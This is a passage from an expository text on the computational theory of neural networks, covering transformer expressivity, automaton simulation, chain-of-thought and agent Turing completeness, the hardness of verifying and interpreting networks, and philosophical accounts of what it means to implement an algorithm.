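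The RASP program solves this problem without a Turing machine's tape or an LSTM's running counter. It needs precision, however, because in a string of n symbols, with n odd, the smallest possible majority exceeds one half by only 1/(2n). Many models store activations in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose values just above one half are 1/256 apart. For odd string lengths of 257 or more, this format would round the smallest majority to exactly one half.

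Boolean RASP is a variant of RASP in which the only values are true and false, and attention copies from a single position. Its programs recognise the same languages as transformers with unique hard attention, so the limits above apply to these programs too.

RASP programs can also be turned into transformer weights with Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind built in 2023. Tracr gives each variable its own part of the activations. It turns each pair of "select" and "aggregate" operations into an attention head (one of several attention operations in a layer). It turns each calculation on single positions into ordinary units. It then arranges the layers so that each value is computed before a later step uses it. Researchers know in advance which algorithm the resulting transformer carries out, so they can use it to check their interpretability methods. Recovering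 a program from trained weights is much harder, though researchers have done it for some small transformers.

### Combining state changes in a tree

Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can follow an automaton through many more symbols than it has layers by working with changes of state instead of states. A 12-layer transformer that followed the automaton one step at a time could read only about 12 symbols.

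A walker in a corridor of four squares, numbered 0 to 3, moves left (L) or right (R) and stays put when a wall is in the way. The walker's square is the state of the automaton, and L and R are its input symbols. Each symbol can be described by where it sends a walker from each of the four squares. R sends walkers on 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 2, 3 and 3, written 1233, and L sends them to 0012. The descriptions of two neighbouring symbols combine into one of the same kind, and so do those of two neighbouring blocks. Combining neighbours in pairs reduces the eight symbols of RRLRRLLR to a single description in three rounds.

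| Round | Blocks, with the squares they send 0, 1, 2 and 3 to |
|---|---|
| Start | R 1233, R 1233, L 0012, R 1233, R 1233, L 0012, L 0012, R 1233 |
| 1 | RR 2333, LR 1123, RL 0122, LR 1123 |
| 2 | RRLR 2333, RLLR 1122 |
| 3 | RRLRRLLR 2222 |

The walker ends on square 2 from any starting square, and following the moves one by one gives the same result. Each round doubles the length of the blocks, so 8 symbols take 3 rounds and 1,024 take 10. All the combinations in a round can happen at the same time, so a transformer needs at most a few layers per round, or about 10 layers for 1,024 symbols. In general, the number of layers needed for a run of T steps is proportional to log T. The layers can stay narrow, because their width grows at most with the square of the number of states.

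### When a constant number of layers is enough

Some automata need even fewer layers. Parity needs one layer for strings of any length. The corridor needs two, with a slight change to the architecture, regardless of the length of the corridor or the string. One layer adds up the moves, and the other finds the last time the walker was at a wall. The walker's current square depends only on that wall and the moves since then.

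The general condition comes from an algebraic theorem that Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved in 1965. It shows that every finite automaton breaks down into simple components, much as a whole number breaks down into primes. Some components are memory units, which hold the latest value written to them. The others permute their states, so every step is reversible. An automaton is solvable if all its reversible components are counters that wrap around, like the parity counter. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can simulate any solvable automaton with a number of layers that depends on the number of states but not on the length of the string. That number of layers can still be large, and the width may have to grow exponentially with the number of states.

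A finite-state machine can track a ball under shuffled cups using one state for each cup. With four cups, wrap-around counters can reproduce any shuffle. With five they cannot, because the shuffles made of an even number of swaps form a component that does not break down further. A single pass through a constant number of layers then cannot track the ball for strings of every length, assuming polynomial width and logarithmic precision, unless constant-depth threshold circuits are as powerful as logarithmic-depth circuits, which most theorists doubt.

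### What training found

These theorems concern what weights can express. To test what training finds, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random strings of 100 symbols labelled with the correct state at every position. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs predicted more than 99 per cent of the states correctly on new strings. Memorising whole strings cannot explain this accuracy, because training used at most a few million of the more than 10³⁰ possible strings.

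Parity needed two layers to reach 99 per cent accuracy, and tracking the full arrangement of five objects needed 13. Solvability did not fully predict the depth needed. The even arrangements of five objects form a group that is not solvable, yet they needed only 7 layers, while those of four objects form a solvable group and needed 10. All the strings had the same length, so the experiment could not test how depth grows with length. Training was also erratic, and with 12 layers the best parity run scored 100 per cent while the median run scored 86.4.

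In networks trained on the corridor, some attention heads spread their attention evenly, as they would to add up the moves, and others attended to the walker's latest visit to a wall. Both patterns match the two-layer construction. Liu and colleagues call this preliminary evidence and do not claim that the networks implement the algorithms in their proofs.

The errors are further evidence about how transformers compute parity. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on 40-bit strings in which half the bits were ones on average. Accuracy fell when they changed the proportion of ones, was lower for totals that had been rare in training, and dropped sharply on longer strings. An unusual total could cause an error in a network that counts the ones and then looks up whether the total is odd, but it should not affect a network that flips a state at each 1. An LSTM made no errors in any of these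 tests.

The LSTM and the transformer thus gave nearly the same answers on strings like those in training, while probably using different algorithms. The two-state machine correctly describes the function that both learned for those strings, but someone who searched the transformer for a unit that stores "even" or "odd" after each symbol might not find one. The automaton also gives no warning of the errors on unusual totals. (Hattie Zhou and colleagues later conjectured that transformers extend to longer inputs when a short RASP-like program solves the task.)

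The transformer could learn the step-by-step method when Liu and colleagues made two changes. They inserted the correct state after each input symbol during training, and at test time the network wrote these states itself and read them back. They also biased attention towards recent tokens. With both changes, the network handled strings of up to 128 bits without error. The written states alone did not improve its performance on longer strings, because it could keep counting without using them.

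### Written reasoning as a tape

Modern language models often write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. Each token they write gives them another pass through all the layers, so the number of layers no longer limits the number of sequential steps. The text also serves as memory.

A transformer can simulate a Turing machine this way by writing a log of the machine's steps instead of the tape. Each entry is one token that records the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. Suppose the machine starts on cell 0 and the log has three entries: write X and move right; write 1 and move right; write X and move left. Adding up the moves shows that the machine is now on cell 1. The second entry records the latest write to that cell, so the current symbol is 1. (If no entry recorded a write there, the symbol would come from the input.) The network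 then looks up the state and symbol in the machine's table and writes the next entry.

Jorge Pérez, Pablo Barceló and Javier Marinkovic published the best-known early proof of this kind in 2021. As Liu and colleagues summarise it, each pass through a three-layer decoder, the part of the network that produces output, performs one step of the Turing machine. The network in the proof needs unlimited precision and hard attention, which puts all its weight on the best match.

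Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) reduced the precision to a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the running time, again with hard attention. Their network, whose size does not depend on the running time, finds the machine's position in a single layer by averaging all the earlier moves. They also showed how the problems a transformer can solve depend on the number of steps it writes. If that number can grow polynomially with the input's length, transformers solve exactly the problems that Turing machines solve in polynomial time. Writing a number of steps proportional to the length is enough for every regular language, including the one for five cups, while writing only logarithmically many adds little.

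Averages over long logs differ by tiny amounts, so low precision breaks this construction. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) avoids the problem by using a larger network for longer runs. The network's activations are only −1, 0 or 1, and it stores positions in binary with one digit per activation. It finds the latest write to a cell by binary search, using about one layer per digit. Depth and width therefore grow with the logarithm of the longest run the network must handle.

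Ordinary transformers use softmax attention, which always gives some weight to the wrong positions. Brösamle and Eckstein bound the total error in the attention weights by 2n·e^(−β), where n is the number of tokens and β is the gap between the best matching score and the next best. For a million tokens, a gap of 16 keeps the error below a quarter. Further units then round every activation within a quarter of −1, 0 or 1 to exactly that value, so errors do not build up. The gap does not shrink as the text gets longer. In earlier constructions it did, which would have required unrealistically large weights. Brösamle and Eckstein estimate that bfloat16 is precise enough for contexts of about 10³⁸ tokens.

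### Summaries instead of a growing log

A log grows with every step, even if the machine reuses the same few cells, so Brösamle and Eckstein also study summarised reasoning. The network periodically writes down the machine's state, head position and tape contents, then discards the earlier text and continues from this summary. The context then needs to grow only with the memory the machine uses, and the size of the network only with the logarithm of that memory.

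They tested both methods by training small transformers to imitate a standard Sudoku search procedure, which tries a digit and backtracks if it leads to a contradiction. A six-layer network learned the procedure well with summaries. With a single growing log, networks of the same size did badly on long runs, even at lengths within their training range of up to 16,384 tokens. Adding two layers fixed this, while using 32-bit activations instead of 16-bit ones made almost no difference. Both results would be expected from the theorems that assume low precision.

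A 12-layer network trained with summaries on Sudoku puzzles that take up to 4,096 tokens solved 99.96 per cent of a random sample of 10,000 test puzzles. It also solved 92 of the 100 hardest, which took between one million and nine million tokens each. Harder Sudokus need more steps but no more memory, so each segment of text stayed about as long as in training. The training data contained the written steps of the procedure, so this experiment shows that a transformer can carry out an algorithm reliably for a very long time, but not that it can discover one.

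### One transformer for inputs of every length

Brösamle and Eckstein construct a separate network for each limit on time or memory. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead ask what a single transformer with fixed weights can do when inputs have no maximum length. They assume softmax attention and the position encoding common in current models, and allow any amount of written reasoning.

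No such transformer with fixed precision can evaluate all arithmetic expressions. The sums 1+1, 1+1+1, 1+1+1+1 and so on all have different answers. In a long enough expression, the rounded position codes begin to repeat and the smallest attention weights become zero, so the network can't distinguish all these sums. Although the text can hold a tape of any length, the network can represent only finitely many positions on it. The same proof applies to any Turing machine whose answers keep changing as some part of the input is repeated.

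Qiao and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited precision, changing one token other than the last in a network with L layers changes the output scores by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n, where n is the length of the text. With three layers, this bound falls by a factor of 250 as the text grows from a thousand tokens to a million. But changing a single digit in a sum changes the correct answer. The gap between the scores for the right token and a wrong one must therefore shrink below any fixed margin as the text grows, and a model that picks tokens partly at random will often pick the wrong one.

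A model that always picks the highest-scoring token needs no margin. For such models, Qiao and colleagues prove that the probability of training finding a transformer that is right on every input is zero, if training never favours any exact setting of the weights and there are few acceptable ways to write out the reasoning. They leave open whether unlimited precision would be enough without such conditions. Brösamle and Eckstein credit Hongjian Jiang and colleagues (2026) with a softmax transformer that simulates Turing machines using weights that do not depend on the running time. The transformer needs precision proportional to that time and exponentially many written steps. Qiao and colleagues count this result among those for inputs of limited length.

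### Agents with outside storage

In this literature, an agent is a system in which ordinary software repeatedly calls a language model and stores the results outside the model. Qiao and colleagues define an agent with a memory, a transformer that decides what to do next, and another that does it, though a single transformer with suitable prompts can fill both roles. Simple tools pass the relevant part of the memory to the transformers and write the transformers' output back to it. This cycle repeats until the transformer that makes the decisions signals the end.

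Such an agent can provably simulate any Turing machine on inputs of every length, using softmax attention and fixed precision. Each cycle performs one step of the machine. The transformers need a constant number of layers, their width depends on the size of the machine's table, and the tools are the same for every machine. But in the proof, the transformers only look up the next state, symbol and move, which an ordinary lookup table could also do. The memory and the loop provide everything that a single transformer lacks.

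Qiao and colleagues also compared three open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operations. Each model either answered in a single response, which could include written reasoning, or worked as an agent that chose and carried out one operation at a time. On expressions with 30 operations, working as an agent raised accuracy by 23 percentage points for Llama3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM4.5-air. On short expressions, the agents sometimes did no better or did worse, because an error in any step spoils the result. Working as an agent reduced GLM4.5-air's mathematical errors from 341 to 126 but increased its badly formatted or cut-off outputs from 11 to 90. Expressions with 30 operations are far too short to test a theorem about unlimited length, so the gains probably come from giving the models easier questions.

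### Which theorems cover deployed models

A deployed language model has fixed weights, fixed precision and a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. Some of these theorems do not apply to such a system.

| Result | Attention and precision | Text or storage | Deployed systems it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | hard attention, unlimited precision | text grows with the run | none, because no computer has unlimited precision |
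| Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) | hard attention, precision grows with the logarithm of the running time | text grows with the run | none exactly; an idealised model of short runs |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, full log | softmax, low precision | text grows with the run, up to a set limit | models whose window holds the whole run |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, summaries | softmax, low precision | text grows with the memory used, up to a set limit | models that continue from summaries, if the task's memory fits the window |
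| Qiao and colleagues, impossibility proofs | softmax, fixed or unlimited precision | text of any length | none with a finite window, but they limit what a longer window alone can achieve |
| Qiao and colleagues, agents | softmax, fixed precision | outside memory that can grow | models that software calls in a loop, with outside storage |

The positive results show only that suitable weights exist.

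Without outside storage, a model that always picks the most likely token is a finite-state machine, because its window can hold only finitely many texts. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of a million tokens allow about 10 to the power of five million possible texts. It may still be more useful to describe the model as a Turing machine, as with a laptop, if the same program would keep working with more memory. A longer window does not guarantee this for a transformer, because in the known low-precision constructions a longer written log needs a larger network. An agent can meet the condition more easily, because someone can add storage without changing the weights.

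In 2023, Dale Schuurmans gave an early example by connecting Flan-U-PaLM, an existing Google language model, to an external memory and having it simulate a small universal Turing machine. A fixed set of prompts specified what the model should do at each step. The weights did not change, so anyone who wanted to read the algorithm this system was running would have to look in the prompts and the memory.

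## Why an equivalent machine may be too large to read or check

A recurrent network with D units of k bits each is equivalent to a finite-state machine with at most 2^(kD) states. For a small network of 100 units with 16 bits each, this limit is 2^1600, or about 10^481, far more than the 10^80 or so atoms in the observable universe. The weights connecting these units would take up about 20 kilobytes.

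The limit can also be far higher than the number of states a network reaches. With 16 bits per unit, the two-unit parity network could have up to 2^32 hidden states, or about 4.3 billion. It reaches only three, and the smallest equivalent automaton has two. Knowing that an equivalent automaton exists therefore gives us almost no information about whether anyone could read it.

### How many states a behaviour needs

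The smallest deterministic automaton for a set of strings is called its minimal automaton. In the 1950s, John Myhill and Anil Nerode found a way to count its states. Two histories, or strings the machine may have read so far, must lead to different states if there is a continuation after which the machine should accept one and reject the other, because from the same state it would treat every continuation alike. If there is no such continuation, the two histories can share a state. The minimal automaton has one state for each group of histories that can share one.

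For parity, the histories 1 and 111 can share a state because both get the same answer whatever follows. The histories 1 and 11 need different states because, if nothing follows, the machine should accept the first and reject the second.

Other simple tasks need far more states. Suppose a machine should accept a string of bits if the 20th bit from the end is a 1. Any two different 20-bit strings differ somewhere, and adding the same bits to the end of both can move that difference to the 20th place from the end, so that they need different answers. (With the third bit from the end instead, 011 and 001 differ in the middle, and adding a 0 gives 0110 and 0010, which need different answers.) The minimal automaton therefore needs a separate state for each of the 2^20 strings, or 1,048,576 states.

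A recurrent network can remember the last 20 symbols and look at the oldest using 20 threshold units in a row. The first unit copies the current symbol, and each of the others copies the previous value of the unit before it. This method is simple, but the equivalent automaton is unreadable because its transition table gives every combination of the 20 bits its own row and cannot represent them as separate bits.

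Given an automaton's full table, a standard algorithm can quickly merge states that give the same results for every continuation of the input. The table for the network with 100 units would be too large to write down, so extraction methods have to work from the network's outputs or from a sample of its hidden states.

### Transformers that are much smaller than their automata

The difference in size can be even greater for transformers. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that the hard-attention transformers they study can be exponentially smaller than any equivalent recurrent network and doubly exponentially smaller than any equivalent automaton. The proof gives one language for each whole number n. The size of the transformer grows only polynomially with n, but the automaton needs at least 2^(2^n) states, which is more than 10^308 for n = 10.

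The proof relies on a counter written out in the input. In a small version, the transformer accepts strings of 16 numbered blocks, such as

0000a#0001b#0010a# … #1111b#

Each block contains a four-bit number, a letter and a # sign. To check that the numbers go up by one, each # attends to the nearest earlier # and compares the bits of the two blocks. Another attention operation checks that neighbouring letters form a permitted pair.

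The shortest accepted string has 96 symbols, so an automaton for this language needs at least 97 states. With fewer, it would visit some state twice while reading the string, and removing the symbols between the two visits would leave a shorter string that it also accepts. With 20-bit numbers, the shortest accepted string has more than a million blocks, while the formula that compares two numbers grows only from 16 bit comparisons to 400.

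The full proof places many of these sequences one after another, like the rows of a table. Each row records the entire tape of a Turing machine at one moment, and the block numbers serve as addresses. Attention finds the most recent block with the same address, which is the same cell one row earlier, and the transformer checks that the machine's rules allow the change. The machine treats 2^n cells as one binary number and counts from all zeros to all ones, which takes at least 2^(2^n) steps. The transformer accepts only complete records of this count, so the automaton needs at least that many states. An equivalent recurrent network therefore needs at least 2^n bits in its hidden state, which is over a billion bits for n = 30.

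The transformer only checks a count already written in the input and does not count this far itself. No real input could contain such a count, since even for n = 5 the shortest accepted string has over four billion symbols. A model with a million-token window would reject every string that fits, and so would an automaton with a single state. The theorem rules out any general conversion that keeps automata small, but it does not show that a deployed model's behaviour within its window needs an enormous automaton. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open whether softmax transformers can be as compact, and describe the evidence on whether training can find compact transformers as mixed.

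### Checking what a network accepts

Compact networks can be hard to check. Two basic problems are emptiness, whether a network accepts any string, and equivalence, whether two networks accept exactly the same strings. For deterministic automata, algorithms can solve both in polynomial time. For hard-attention transformers, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that both are EXPSPACE-complete, which means they are among the hardest problems solvable with memory exponential in the size of the description. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve them, and under standard assumptions they take doubly exponential time.

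The counter shows why emptiness is so hard to decide. For a given Turing machine, we can build a small transformer that accepts only valid records of the machine's successful runs on a tape with exponentially many cells. Deciding whether the transformer accepts at least one string then means deciding whether the machine has such a run. Equivalence is at least as hard to decide, because testing whether a transformer is equivalent to one that rejects everything is the same as testing emptiness.

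Anyone who extracts an automaton from a recurrent language model would also like to know how closely the two match. In *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) prove that no algorithm can always decide whether a ReLU network with unlimited precision and a probabilistic automaton give every string the same probability. Their proof uses an automaton with one state and one symbol, *a*. At each step it either stops or writes another *a*, each with probability 1/2. The network runs a Turing machine in its hidden state, using Siegelmann and Sontag's construction. It gives the same two probabilities as the automaton unless the Turing machine halts, at which point a unit in the network switches from 0 to 1 and raises the probability of another *a* to 2/3. The network and the automaton are therefore equivalent exactly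 when the Turing machine never halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every Turing machine.

With fixed precision, a computer could in principle compare the network and the automaton state by state, but this can take too long to be practical. Marzouk and de la Higuera ask whether the two models' probabilities differ by more than a set amount on any string up to a given length. They prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly, even for networks that need only two bits per number. But the difficulty comes from the automaton, which encodes a logic puzzle and can move to several states on the same symbol. The network in the proof has two units that always stay at zero, so the result doesn't show that the network itself is hard to understand.

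### What undecidability means for a finite network

Marzouk and de la Higuera also cite Rice's theorem, which concerns properties of what programs compute, such as whether a program accepts at least one input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. They conclude that recurrent networks cannot avoid a trade-off between expressive power and interpretability. They measure interpretability by how hard it is to extract a finite-state machine from the network.

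Rice's theorem depends on unlimited memory, so it does not apply to a network with fixed precision. Even where it applies, it only rules out a single method that works for all programs, so people can still prove that a particular sorting program sorts correctly. The theorem also concerns what a program computes, whereas mechanistic interpretability tries to explain the steps the program takes.

No algorithm can decide, for every ReLU recurrent network with unlimited precision, whether the network accepts at least one input, a question known as the emptiness problem (*Verification of Neural Networks*, lecture notes, Bollig, 2026). Feed-forward ReLU networks are easier to check because they have a fixed number of layers and no loop. An algorithm can always decide whether some input within given bounds leads to an output within given bounds, even when the inputs are real numbers, but this problem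 is NP-hard.

Exact equivalence may also be the wrong test for trained weights. Bollig compares two networks with three ReLU units each. The first uses only the weights 1, −1 and 0, and returns the larger of its two inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. An exact check would only tell us that the second network does not compute the maximum. It would be more useful to know that the network comes close to the maximum on these inputs, and how large its error can get on others.

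### Searching for a circuit

Researchers often look for a small part of a network that produces a particular behaviour instead of describing the entire network. They call this part a circuit, which is different from a Boolean circuit in complexity theory. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) analyses this search in feed-forward networks. Many versions of the problem are NP-hard or worse, even in shallow networks, and many are also hard to approximate.

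The difficulty depends on how small the circuit has to be. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate this with a network that has two input bits, x1 and x2, and six components:

v1 = x2, v2 = x1, v3 = x1, v4 = x1 ⊕ x2, v5 = x1 ⊕ x2, v6 = x2 ⊕ x2

The operation ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. The network combines all six components with ⊕. Equal values cancel, so the output is always x2. Several smaller circuits give the same output.

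| Type of circuit | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing at least one particular component breaks it | v1 to v5 |
| Locally minimal | removing any single component breaks it | v1, v2 and v3 |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of components breaks it | v2 and v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | no working circuit has fewer components | v1 |

In the circuit of v1, v2 and v3, the last two components cancel each other out. Removing only one of them changes the output, but removing both does not.

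A quasi-minimal circuit is easy to find. Removing a network's components one at a time in a fixed order eventually breaks it, so at some point a single removal makes a working network fail. Binary search finds one such removal in about 10 tests for a network of 1,000 components. Finding a locally minimal circuit can take on the order of a million tests, and trying every possible circuit would take 2^1000 tests.

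Even a small circuit that always gives the right output may not show which method the network uses. For example, the circuit v1 copies x2, while v2 and v4 together calculate x2 as x1 ⊕ (x1 ⊕ x2).

### Worst cases and typical networks

A worst-case hardness proof shows that no fast algorithm works for every network, assuming NP-hard problems have no fast algorithm. It leaves open whether trained networks are among the hard cases. The networks in these proofs encode logic puzzles or huge counters, and training may rarely produce anything similar.

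Hadad and colleagues provide some evidence for this reply. They place a copy of a candidate circuit next to the full network, give both the same input, and use existing verification software to prove that their outputs differ by at most a set amount. The proof covers every input in a region around chosen examples. They obtained circuits with this guarantee for vision models that are standard in verification research. When they instead chose circuits by testing sample inputs, tiny changes to an input could make a circuit stop matching the network.

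These guarantees hold only near the chosen examples and do not show that the circuit is understandable. They also concern vision models, and Bergsträßer and colleagues consider transformers largely out of reach of current verification tools. They suggest looking for classes of transformer that cannot contain large counters, since these might be easier to check. A general theorem about typical trained networks would need a precise account of what training produces, and nobody has one. For now, worst-case hardness is a good reason to doubt that one method will work on every network, though it is only weak evidence that a particular network cannot be read or checked.

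### Most programs have no short description

Unlimited computing power would not help if the network had no short description. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, argues that a full list of a network's matrices is not an informative algorithm, because an algorithm should describe a computation briefly and in a way people can understand. He fixes a function f that grows more slowly than n, such as the square root of n. A program of size n has an f-succinct algorithm if it implements an algorithm of size at most f(n). With the square root, a program of a million bits would have to implement an algorithm of at most 1,000 bits to meet this definition.

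Seiller states that the proportion of programs with an f-succinct algorithm tends to zero as programs get larger. There are too few short descriptions to cover most large programs. There are 2^1000 programs of 1,000 bits but fewer than 2^501 descriptions of at most 500 bits. If a fixed procedure turns each description into one program, fewer than one program in 10^150 has a description that short. Seiller concludes that we should not expect "generic parameter configurations" of a neural network to have succinct algorithms.

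This count treats two networks as different programs if they differ in one bit of one weight. But small changes to a network's weights often leave its method unchanged, and reordering the units in a layer together with their connections always does. A layer of 100 units has about 10^158 possible orders. The proportion of weight settings that carry out some short method can therefore be larger than the proportion that have short exact descriptions. Seiller's argument requires the fixed procedure because, under his definition, many programs can implement the same algorithm.

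The more common reply is that trained weights are not a random sample of programs. Training adjusts them to fit examples, and the examples often follow rules. Software written by people is not a random sample either. Programmers routinely write programs that have short descriptions, although almost all long strings of bits have none. Seiller leaves open whether trained networks contain succinct algorithms that someone could recover. His result undermines the inference that a network must contain a readable algorithm because it is a program, since most programs do not, but it does not give the probability that a trained network has one.

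### Facts and the method that retrieves them

Training can also fill a network with information that can't be compressed. Suppose a network stores a million unrelated facts, each pairing a name with one of 1,000 equally likely answers. Each answer needs about 10 bits, so a million need about 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. By the same counting argument, no description could reliably store them in much less space. The method for using them may still be as short as finding the name and returning the answer next to it.

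A large table avoids this problem if all its entries follow one short rule. The carrying procedure, for example, can replace a million-entry addition table. But no such rule gives a country's capital from its name. Many cases fall in between, such as the past tense of English verbs, which needs a rule for regular verbs and a list for irregular ones.

A network that uses even a tenth of its bits for unrelated facts will fail Seiller's test once it is large enough, if the algorithm has to include those facts. The facts alone take up a tenth of the network's size, while the description the test permits is a smaller and smaller fraction of that size as the network grows. The network may still have an intelligible method. Seiller's definition of an algorithm separates the control steps from the data they act on, and the control steps may be short enough to read even if the data are not.

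The same weights in a network can contribute both to finding a fact and to storing it, whereas ordinary software usually keeps the code that searches a database in a different file from the records. To read the network's method and leave the facts as a list, someone would first have to work out how to separate the two.

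## What it means for a network to implement an algorithm

To find an algorithm in a network's weights, we first need to define what it means for the network to implement one. A natural definition is that a system implements an algorithm if its states match the algorithm's states and change in step with them. This definition also needs to restrict which matches count, because if any match is allowed, a rock implements every finite-state machine.

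### Rocks and walls

The philosopher Hilary Putnam defended that conclusion in his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. He wanted to show that running the right program is not enough to have a mind, because if it were, a rock would have a mind. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument using the example of a machine that takes no input and alternates between two states, A and B. The argument runs roughly as follows.

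1. A rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because gravity and radiation from outside keep changing it.
2. Its history from 12:00 to 12:07 therefore divides into seven one-minute stages, s1 to s7, that have no total state in common.
3. We may group these stages however we like. Let a mean "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and let b mean "s2, s4 or s6".
4. A system implements a machine if some mapping takes its physical states to the machine's states in such a way that each state causes the right next one.
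5. The rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, which maps to A, B, A, B, A, B, A, and each stage causes the next. So the rock implements the machine.

The same method works for any other machine without input. For machines with inputs and outputs, Putnam made the weaker claim that any system with the right outputs implements the machine. By that standard, a lookup table for addition would implement the carrying procedure.

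Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, similarly argued that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He thought a stricter definition of computation could probably rule out the wall. His deeper point was that computation is not a physical property like mass, because a voltage or a molecule counts as a 0 or a 1 only if an observer treats it as one. *Searle's Wall* (2013) replies that similar reasoning about motion and meaning leads to conclusions nobody accepts, and that on Searle's account nothing would compute anything.

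### Transitions that never happened

Chalmers allows the strange groupings in step 3 but argues that the rock fails step 4 once we take "causes" seriously. An implementation must support counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. If the rock had been a little warmer at 12:03, it might have gone from a to some state outside both groups. If the machine's table has states that did not come up in those seven minutes, nothing in the rock corresponds to them. Putnam matched only one run of the machine, known as a trace, but the table covers every run the machine could make.

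Chalmers then shows that this reply isn't enough by itself. Suppose the object contains a clock (a part that reliably passes through a series of states) and a dial (a part that stays in whichever position someone puts it). The clock makes the transitions reliable, and the dial's other positions provide states for the parts of the table that the run missed. Any object with both parts implements every machine without input, including its counterfactual transitions. Chalmers concludes that such machines have too little structure to be interesting, since each state has only one possible successor.

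Inputs make implementation harder because the system's responses must also be correct for symbols it could have received but didn't. But a record of past inputs can make even this requirement too easy to meet. Suppose a device gives the right parity for every string of bits and keeps a record of all the bits so far. We can map the record 1 to "odd", 10 to "odd", 101 to "even" and so on. Every transition in the table for parity then holds, whatever the next bit is, so the device implements the two-state machine even if it gets its answers some other way. Chalmers's example is a device that always outputs zero. If it has a dial and a record of its inputs, it also implements a machine that tests whether each number is prime and then outputs zero regardless of the result.

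This loophole matters for transformers because they have such a record in the activations they keep for every token, at least up to the length of their window. Any transformer that answers parity questions correctly would count as implementing the two-state machine, but the errors of trained transformers suggest that some of them instead count the ones and look up whether the total is odd.

Chalmers solves this by giving the states parts. In his combinatorial state automaton, a state is a list of values, each value must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and each region must change as the rules for its value require. Such an automaton can compute no more than an ordinary finite-state machine, but far fewer systems implement it. The network that remembers the last 20 bits can be described either way. To implement the automaton with 1,048,576 unstructured states, a system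 only needs enough distinguishable states with the right transitions. To implement a 20-place memory, it needs 20 parts that can vary independently, each taking its value from the one before. A theorem that turns a network into an unstructured table therefore discards the information that could distinguish one algorithm from another.

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) answers Chalmers by defending the weaker claim that, over a finite period, every open system implements the trace of a program's run. He is concerned with whether the states of a mind could be the states of a computer. A trace is of little use to someone reading weights, who wants an algorithm that predicts what the network would do with other inputs.

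### Swapping intermediate values

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of describing an information-processing system: what it computes and why, the representations and algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry the algorithm out. Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, gives a simple example in which knowing what a network computes is not enough to determine its algorithm. A network that maps 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 4, 6, 8 and 10 might double the input and add two, or add one and double the sum. For an input of 3, the intermediate value is 6 under the first method and 4 under the second, but the output is 8 either way.

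Researchers use causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues adapted to neural networks in 2021, to look for these intermediate values by changing them. They first align each variable in the algorithm with some part of the network. They then run the network on two inputs, copy the aligned activations from the second run into the first, and finish the first run. They make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the outputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the outputs agree.

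This test can't distinguish 2x + 2 from 2(x + 1). In both algorithms the output depends only on the middle value, so copying that value from the run on x = 3 into the run on x = 1 gives 8 either way. Setting the middle value to 5 would give 7 under the first algorithm and 10 under the second, but to do that we need to know how the network encodes the value. A unit that holds 2x can also be read as holding x + 1, by halving its value and adding one.

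The test becomes informative if the added number is a second input, z. Then one algorithm computes 2x and adds 2z, while the other computes x + z and doubles it. The first run, with x = 1 and z = 1, gives 4, and the second, with x = 3 and z = 5, gives 16.

| Algorithm | Middle value, first run | Middle value, second run | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| compute 2x, then add 2z | 2 | 6 | 6 + 2 = 8 |
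| compute x + z, then double | 2 | 8 | 2 × 8 = 16 |

A network whose only hidden unit stores x + z outputs 16 after the swap, so it implements the second algorithm and not the first. A network that stores 2x in one unit and 2z in another outputs 8 if we swap only the unit for 2x, but 16 if we swap both. The two units always add up to twice x + z, so we can align the variable x + z with the pair, and the network passes the test for both algorithms.

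One variable often has to be aligned with several units because trained networks tend to spread information out. Suppose two units hold a + b and a − b. Neither unit stores a by itself, and swapping the value of either one changes both a and b. To change only a, a researcher must convert the activations into a and b, swap a, and convert them back. If a = 3 and b = 1, the units hold 4 and 2, and replacing a with 5 should change them to 6 and 4.

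The function that makes this conversion is called the alignment map. Geiger and colleagues later developed a method that learns the map by gradient descent, adjusting it until swaps in the network have the effects the algorithm predicts. Their maps were linear, meaning they only multiplied activations by fixed numbers and added the results.

### When the map does the work

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the maps don't have to be linear, any network that solves a task implements any algorithm for the task, under fairly weak conditions. Different inputs must produce different states in every layer, every possible output must be reachable from some state of each layer, and the network must have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. The possible inputs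 must also form a countable set, as texts do.

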